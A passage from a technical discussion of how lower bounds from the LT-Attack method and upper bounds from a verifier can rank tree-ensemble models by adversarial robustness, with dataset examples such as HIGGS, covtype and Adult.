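Using both bounds avoids these errors. One model is certainly more robust than another, on the inputs tested, if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. By this standard, the ℓ∞ averages from LT-Attack and the verifier show, without the MILP, that robust training improved robustness on seven of the nine datasets. The gap is narrow only on HIGGS, where the robust model's lower bound is 0.005 and the standard model's upper bound is 0.004. On ijcnn1 and covtype the intervals overlap slightly, so exact values are needed to show that the robust models are more robust.

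The closer models are in robust accuracy, the tighter the bounds must be to rank them. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues measured exact robust accuracy for several kinds of ensemble. On a fraud-detection dataset, the medians ranged from 3% for standard boosted models to 78% for the best robust ones, so even rough bounds would have separated those two. On the Adult dataset of census records, all the medians were between 81% and 85%, so bounds a few points apart could not have ranked the models.

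That team had considered using LT-Attack to compare candidate models during tuning, but its preliminary results were inconsistent, and they kept the exact solver.
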